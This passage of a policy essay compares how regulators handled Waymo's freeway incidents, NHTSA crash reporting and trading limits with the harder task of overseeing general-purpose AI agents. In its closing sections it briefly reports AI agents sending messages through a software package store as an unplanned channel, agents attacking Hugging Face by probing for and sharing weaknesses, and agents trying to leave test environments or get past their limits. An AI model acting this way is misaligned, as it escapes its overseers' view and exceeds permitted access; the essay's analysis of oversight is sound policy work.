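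On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but let them keep driving on other streets (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other states and later issued two further recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

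California restricted the dangerous use within a week, without waiting for a crash and without ending the rest of the service. The system was weaker at checking the repair. Waymo returned to freeways after its June recall, and about three months later its cars entered another construction zone. School buses raise the same concern. In November, NHTSA began examining whether a 2025 software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents came after the update. Waymo's cars may also have driven more miles after the update, so this doesn't necessarily mean it failed, but it is a good reason to test a repair independently.

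Federal regulators are also turning towards rules on behaviour. In June 2026, they proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July, NHTSA's head told companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The White House budget office listed a planned rule that would identify driving skills NHTSA could assess with objective, repeatable tests. NHTSA would first ask for public comments, so binding tests may be years away.

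### What crash reports can show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver assistance. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 significantly eased some of these duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. For example, companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

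The reports helped federal authorities hold Cruise accountable, because its misleading account of the crash was itself an offence. They are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticises the amended order for doing little about crashes that companies fail to report. The reports also don't give the distance each fleet has driven. A company with 40 crashes in 10 million miles looks worse on totals alone than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, even though its crash rate is lower. California's new rules also require companies to report mileage.

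Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads in similar conditions. The figures also don't measure the effect of regulation, since Waymo might have built equally safe cars without California's permits.

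Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the construction zone incidents on Highway 101. California's new rules partly fill this gap by requiring data on hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. Reporting laws for AI agents could similarly cover blocked logins and attempts to leave a test environment.

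### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

An order to buy shares has to pass through a broker and an exchange, so regulators know where to put a check. A general office agent can act through email, a browser, a code editor and many other tools. A company could make all its agent's payments go through one system with a daily limit, much as brokers do with trades, but it would struggle to do the same for everything else the agent does. For example, OpenAI's agents sent messages through a store of software packages, which nobody had designed as a communication channel.

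The damage an office agent could do is also harder to measure. A broker can measure exposure in dollars, but a limit of ten deleted files a day would allow an agent to delete ten patient records. Exchanges can also sometimes undo mistakes, as they did after the flash crash by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Nobody can undo the leak once an agent has posted confidential data online.

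Trading and driverless cars are unusually well recorded. Exchanges log which broker sent an order and when, and many cameras and sensors record what a driverless car does. Even so, regulators spent months reconstructing the flash crash. The SEC then decided in 2012 to require a single audit trail for US markets, but brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. Lawmakers who require logs from AI agents can therefore expect shared standards to take time, especially if the logs come from thousands of unrelated businesses.

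Trading programs and driverless cars also each do one job. Regulators writing rules for cars can draw on a century of traffic law and list situations that every car will meet, such as school buses and roadworks. Waymo's cars still had trouble with both. Regulators of a general-purpose office agent would have to foresee a much wider range of mistakes.

Most importantly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for weaknesses and shared what they found, whereas Knight's faulty program was not looking for a way around its limits and a robotaxi doesn't try to escape from its permitted area. Trading regulators have dealt with people who try to evade rules, but those people can lose a licence or go to prison if caught. The record of trading limits and driving permits is therefore better evidence about agents that make mistakes, like Replit's, than about skilled agents that try to get past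 their limits.
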